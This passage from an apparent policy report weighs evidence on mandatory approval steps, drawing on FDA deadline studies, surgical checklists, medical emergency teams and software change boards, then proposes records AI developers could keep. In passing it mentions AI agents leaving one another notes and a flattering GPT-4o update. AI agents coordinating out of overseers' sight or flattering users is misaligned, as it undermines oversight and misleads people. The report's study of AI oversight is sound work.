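Hospitals again have better data. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events in which care harmed Medicare patients. Hospital administrators said most of the others went unreported because staff had not thought of them as something to report. Clear examples of what to report might have changed that, but protection from retaliation would not have. The same is probably true for an AI researcher who sees agents leaving one another notes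 and takes it for an ordinary training fault.

OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to publishing how many concerns it receives, how long it takes to review them or how often they change a decision. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year from 2027. The summary will cover only reports that reach the attorney general, but it should provide the first regular public count.

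## Whether mandatory approval steps improve decisions

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work stops unless somebody can show that an alert is false. A mandatory approval step similarly holds a release until a named person or body agrees to it. Such steps stop some bad releases and delay some good ones. Economists have worked out in theory how to balance these effects, but most of the evidence on what happens in practice comes from medicine, drug regulation and ordinary software.

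### How several approvals combine

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz asked how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one unit can approve it. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees, where a project needs a certain number of votes.

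Suppose each reviewer approves a sound release with probability *g* and an unsound one with probability *b*. If *k* reviewers judge independently and all must approve, a sound release passes with probability *g*^*k* and an unsound one with probability *b*^*k*. The table uses invented values of *g* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3.

| Rule | Sound releases approved | Unsound releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
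| Two reviewers, both must agree | 81% | 9% |
| Three reviewers, all must agree | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers, two must agree | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Three reviewers who must all approve a release let through less than a tenth as many unsound releases as a single reviewer does. They also hold up 27% of sound releases, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. A majority vote stops more unsound releases and holds up fewer sound ones than a single reviewer does, but it stops far fewer unsound releases than a unanimous vote.

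Suppose 90 of every 100 proposed releases are sound, and a single reviewer would delay nine of those and approve three of the ten unsound ones. If reviewers err independently at those rates, requiring three approvals would delay about 24 sound releases and let through about one unsound release in every 370 proposals. The second reviewer would delay about four sound releases for every unsound one stopped, the third about 12 and a fourth about 35. A third reviewer is therefore worthwhile only if an unsound release does more harm than about 12 delays. That is plausible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less so for a change to a chatbot's tone.

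Engineers can build a very reliable system from unreliable parts by using enough of them. Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that perfect reliability would take an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite budget.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which they won't if they all read the same test report, as OpenAI's advisory group, chief executive and board committee do. Extra readers can't make up for a fault that the report leaves out, but a tester who ran a different test might find it.

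A shared deadline also makes multiple approvals less effective. If haste raises each reviewer's chance of approving an unsound release from 30% to 67%, three hurried reviewers are no more likely to stop it than one reviewer with enough time. Reviewers may also read less carefully when they know two colleagues will read the same report. Requiring more approvals is therefore a poor substitute for giving reviewers more time or information.

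### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to collect fees from drug makers and gave it deadlines in return. The FDA had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, or within six for drugs that might fill an important medical need. In 1997 Congress cut the 12-month limit to ten months.

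In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Drugs approved in those two months were more likely to have serious safety problems later. One of these drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

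The FDA immediately disputed the figures. Its own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug reviews, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Douglas Throckmorton, another FDA official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

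Carpenter corrected the study that July. He admitted he and his colleagues had missed four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said the FDA's records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results.

| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
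|---|---|---|
| Drugs with serious safety problems, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| The same, corrected in July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed cases could change the comparison substantially. If four of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the percentages would narrow to 11% and 7%. The two sides may also have counted deadlines differently. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data fell in the two-month window, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority".

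Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with 337 drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They accounted for the disease, the maker's experience, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and whether the FDA had given the drug priority. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, however, and the standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawal figure.

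Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted committees of outside experts less often before deciding on a drug after Congress introduced the deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed to get fewer of these consultations than other drugs, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that deadlines limited their talks with advisers and led them to rush drug labels at the end of a review.

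Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the question in *Time Enough for Safety*, after correcting what they called clear errors in the data and adding other factors that might explain the results. They found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and later safety problems. Nardinelli, who had answered the 2008 study as an FDA economist, had reason to defend the agency, and Carpenter had reason to defend his published finding. It is fairly well established that the FDA hurried to decide before its deadlines, but the harm this did is still disputed.

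Evidence from other countries makes the harm more plausible. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. These dates do not depend on when a company applied, so the official review clock cannot easily explain the pattern. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that December accounted for 21% of a typical year's approvals across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. In the United States alone, December's share was about 15%.

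Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The researchers looked for evidence that regulators left the hardest cases until last or that companies timed their applications to get a hurried review, and found none. They estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate is uncertain because doctors and companies report only some suspected harms and often can't be sure the drug caused them. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

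The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or putting some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before the approval becomes final. An AI developer could likewise hold releases approved in the last few days before a conference for a second review. The FDA is separate from the companies it reviews and can refuse an application. If deadlines affect even its decisions, they probably also affect those of an advisory group inside a company that wants to launch.

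### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers evidence on what happens when an authority adds a new review step. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes the World Health Organization's checklist, which has 19 items that staff go through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and at the end of the operation. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the procedure, and discuss what might go wrong.

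Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing about 3,700 patients treated before its introduction with about 3,950 treated after. The rate of deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes in the same months could have contributed. Hospitals that volunteer for such a study may also be unusually keen to improve.

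Within weeks the British health service began a national programme, and other authorities followed. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

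| | Haynes: before | Haynes: after | Ontario: before | Ontario: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant change in deaths. The checklist may still have helped, because Urbach and colleagues' estimate is consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range excludes the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues had reported, but if the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it would mean 60 fewer deaths in every 100,000 operations.

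Supporters of the checklist blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande argued in a 2019 *BMJ* debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, that three months was too short and that most of the operations were minor outpatient procedures, after which few patients die. The Ontario data weaken both objections. Results were similar over longer periods, and among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. People who had led the checklist's introduction in Canada also criticized the study's methods in a response published by Longwoods, though they had a stake in the outcome.

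A better explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the steps. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist at Harvard, thought such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In Colorado, researchers who watched operations instead of relying on reports found incomplete use that varied by surgical specialty (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). If Ontario's teams really used the checklist in 30% of operations, and it cut deaths by 30% when they did, overall deaths would have fallen by 9%, which is about what happened. But a general improvement in surgery could have caused the same fall even if the checklist had no effect.

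Haynes and Gawande point to places that supported their hospitals better. In Scotland, where the checklist was compulsory but came with a national safety programme, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%, with no similar change among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, these deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme. In the same debate, David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that South Carolina as a whole showed no effect, and that hospitals able to finish a long programme differ from those that drop out. This objection is serious for the South Carolina result but less so for the Scottish one, which covered a whole country. However, the Scottish programme included more than the checklist.

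Training alone may not be enough, since 97 of Ontario's 101 hospitals had used a special intervention or educational programme. However, a single lecture would have counted, and the study doesn't show how many hospitals did more.

### Emergency teams that staff did not call

Hospitals have also tested escalation rules. Many have a medical emergency team, which brings intensive-care skills to an ordinary ward before a patient's heart stops. Nurses may call the team when a patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit, or just because they are worried. This last criterion lets them act on the kind of vague concern that OpenAI set aside when it launched its flattering GPT-4o update.

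In the MERIT trial (Hillman and colleagues, 2005), researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team, while the other 11 made no change. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the checklist studies. Over six months, the hospitals with the new teams had 5.3 cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.9 in the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

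The new rule increased emergency calls to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the control hospitals. But staff called the team for only a minority of the patients who had crossed a limit well before a serious event, so the trial mostly measured the effect of a rule that staff did not follow. The control hospitals also improved during the trial, perhaps because their staff had heard about the idea, and the trial's 23 hospitals were too few to detect a modest benefit.

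Chen and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the MERIT data and found that cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths were less common where a larger share of the calls came early. This fits the idea that the rule works when people use it, but the researchers did not assign early calling at random. Well-run wards may call early and also do many other things better.

Later reviews are more favourable, though they mostly combine before-and-after studies. Chan and colleagues (2010) reviewed 18 studies covering nearly 1.3 million admissions and found that the teams were associated with a 34% fall in adult cardiac arrests outside intensive care, but no clear fall in hospital deaths. This may be partly because the teams often discuss with dying patients whether they want resuscitation, and a death without a resuscitation attempt may not count as a cardiac arrest. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015) reviewed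 29 studies and did find about 13% fewer hospital deaths. The teams probably help, but by less than the fall in cardiac arrests suggests.

The hospitals' experience suggests that any developer with an escalation rule should review bad outcomes and count how often the rule's criteria had been met beforehand but nobody escalated. Counting only how often people invoke the rule would miss these cases.

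### Change-approval boards in software

Many companies require a manager or a change-advisory board to approve changes to important software. The board usually meets on fixed days and reads the developers' written description of the change. DORA, a research group now part of Google, has surveyed people who work in software about such practices for years.

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. Teams that needed approval from outside the team released changes less often, took longer to deliver them and were slower to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents who needed formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group with the weakest software delivery, and the researchers again found no evidence that approval was associated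 with fewer failures.

A likely reason is that a board member who sees 40 changes in an afternoon can't know much about any of them. Developers waiting for the board may also save up their changes and release them together, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a fault. DORA recommends that a teammate review each change during development, with automated tests to catch common errors. A second person must still approve each change, but that person understands the code and can read it the same day.

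These surveys can't show that approval boards cause slow delivery. A bank may deliver slowly and have a board because its systems are old and fragile. Suppose 20% of the bank's changes would fail without a board, and the board prevents half of those failures. If 10% of changes fail at a newer company with no board, both would report the same failure rate, and the board would appear to have no effect. DORA's respondents were also volunteers who estimated their own failure rates, and those rates count a misplaced button the same as a lost database.

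AI releases differ from most of the changes in the DORA surveys. A team that makes small changes every day can usually reverse a bad one within minutes, so waiting a week for approval does more harm than good. A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't reverse that decision. The DORA results are a reasonable argument against sending every edit to a chatbot's instructions to a committee outside the team, but they give little reason to avoid a slow review of a new frontier model.

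### What separated useful steps from paperwork

The four kinds of step differ in ways that may explain their results.

| Step | Did people really use it? | Did it add information? | Could it stop the action? | When did it take place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Yes, the law requires it | Yes, from the agency's reviewers and sometimes outside experts | Yes | After the company's trials, sometimes with a rushed ending |
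| Surgical checklist | Almost always on paper, less often in practice | Yes, if team members spoke up | In principle, if someone objected | Minutes before surgery, for its main checks |
| Emergency team | For a minority of the patients who qualified | Yes, from intensive-care staff | No, but it could change the treatment | Hours before a collapse, if staff called early |
| Outside change board | Usually | Little beyond the developers' description | Yes | After the work was finished |

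Of these features, actual use of the approval step has the best support. Differences in use are the simplest explanation of why a checklist or an emergency team did less in a large study than in an enthusiastic hospital. Use is also the easiest feature to fake, because the person who ticks the box often reports the compliance figure. So someone else has to watch a sample of reviews, as the observers in Colorado did.

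The evidence on change boards suggests that the power to stop a change is of little use to reviewers who know only what the developers have told them. An approval step helps most when reviewers bring facts of their own, for the same reason that groups in a hidden-profile task need to pool what their members know. At an AI developer, the reviewer could be a tester who has run separate tests or a security engineer who has read the week's alerts. xAI promised that nobody could change Grok's instructions without review, which added a second person to the decision, but this helps only if that person sees how the chatbot behaves after the change.

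Early review seems to matter, but the effect of timing is hard to separate from other factors. An early call to a medical emergency team leaves time for treatment, while a change board that meets after the work is finished can only approve it or send it back. For a model release, a review halfway through training could still lead to changes in the safeguards or the launch date. A review on the last afternoon can do little except delay a launch that customers may already expect, so objecting carries more personal risk.

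None of these studies isolated the effect of giving reviewers the power to block a decision, so the case for binding over advisory review depends mostly on reasoning. Advisory review still helps if the decision-maker listens, and binding review will sometimes block a sound release, as the arithmetic of unanimous approval shows. Binding review is easier to justify for decisions that risk grave and irreversible harm than for ordinary product decisions.

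### What AI developers have measured

No AI developer appears to have published a comparison of decisions made with and without a mandatory approval step. Most outside studies examine what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, with scores ranging from 8% to 35%. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and concluded that it did not guarantee any particular protective measure, partly because the chief executive could approve a release regardless.

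These studies are useful for finding loopholes in companies' written frameworks, but they don't test how companies apply them. A company may have careful reviewers despite a vague framework, or may ignore an excellent one before a launch.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying conduct. They scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done about eight commitments made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights. Since the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, a company that scored zero might have done nothing or might have kept its security arrangements secret.

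Outsiders find it hard to check whether a developer has followed a rule when the rule's meaning is unsettled. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

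The outside assessments that OpenAI has agreed to mostly cover its monitoring and its models' behaviour, so they do not measure whether the Safety Advisory Group's reviews lead to better releases. Transluce plans to look at release decisions, and that work may come closer to measuring this.

OpenAI's incidents allow only a very weak before-and-after comparison. In September, with the 30-minute rule in force, staff took about half as long to act on an alert as they had in July. The rule may have helped, but there was only one incident before it and one after, and OpenAI had also improved its monitoring and just been through a public scandal. Haynes and colleagues compared thousands of patients before and after a checklist was introduced, and the effect they found was still smaller when a whole province adopted it.

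### Data that would allow a test

Developers could produce much better evidence from records they already partly keep. For alerts, a useful log would contain the time, the people who saw the alert, their verdict and what later proved true. It would have to include the alerts that staff dismissed, because otherwise the company could count needless pauses but couldn't tell how often carrying on was a mistake.

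Objections need a similar record, written before anyone knows the outcome. A tester who objects to a launch could state what is likely to go wrong and by when. The company would note whether the decision-maker agreed and, if the release went ahead, whether the problem appeared. After a few years, these records would show how often overruled objectors were right, which nobody can now say about the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. The company would learn less about releases it stopped, because the predicted harm could not occur, but it could learn something by continuing to test the withheld model.

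Researchers could use review times to run a version of Carpenter's study. For each release, the company would record when reviewers received the test report, when they approved the release and how long remained before the planned launch. Researchers could then check whether approvals cluster just before launch dates and whether the releases approved then need more corrections later. They would have to allow for difficulty, as the FDA's economists insisted, because hard cases may take longer to review and go wrong more often.

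Even with complete records, a developer would probably have too few bad releases to judge an approval step by counting them. Suppose it makes 50 releases a year, five of them unsound, and a new approval step cuts the chance of approving an unsound one from 30% to 10%. The chance of a year without a bad release would rise from 17% to 59%, so one such year would be only weak evidence that the step works. Near misses, such as a serious fault that a reviewer found a day before launch, would add information if staff agreed on what counts as one.

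Testing reviewers with planted faults would give an answer sooner. An outside assessor could mix made-up test reports into their ordinary work, some describing a serious problem and others a harmless oddity. If 60 of these reports described serious problems, reviewers with a 30% error rate would miss about 18 and those with a 10% error rate about six, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The same exercise would show how many harmless oddities reviewers wrongly treat as serious, and whether they do worse on the day before a launch. Reviewers may be more careful if they suspect a test, so the results would probably understate their usual error rate.

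A company could also introduce a new approval step to teams at different times, in random order, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Researchers tested the surgical checklist this way in two hospitals, where it reduced complications but did not significantly reduce deaths. This method would suit alerts and small updates, which are common enough to compare, but not frontier releases, which are rare and which no company should review less carefully for the sake of an experiment.

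Lawsuits are a practical obstacle to keeping a written log of overruled objections. A state attorney general would ask for the log after an accident, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write the objections down. Publishing only yearly totals would protect some trade secrets but would not keep the log out of court. Lawmakers could protect routine near-miss reports from use in court, as some do for hospitals' internal safety reviews, while still giving investigators access to evidence of concealment or deliberate rule-breaking.
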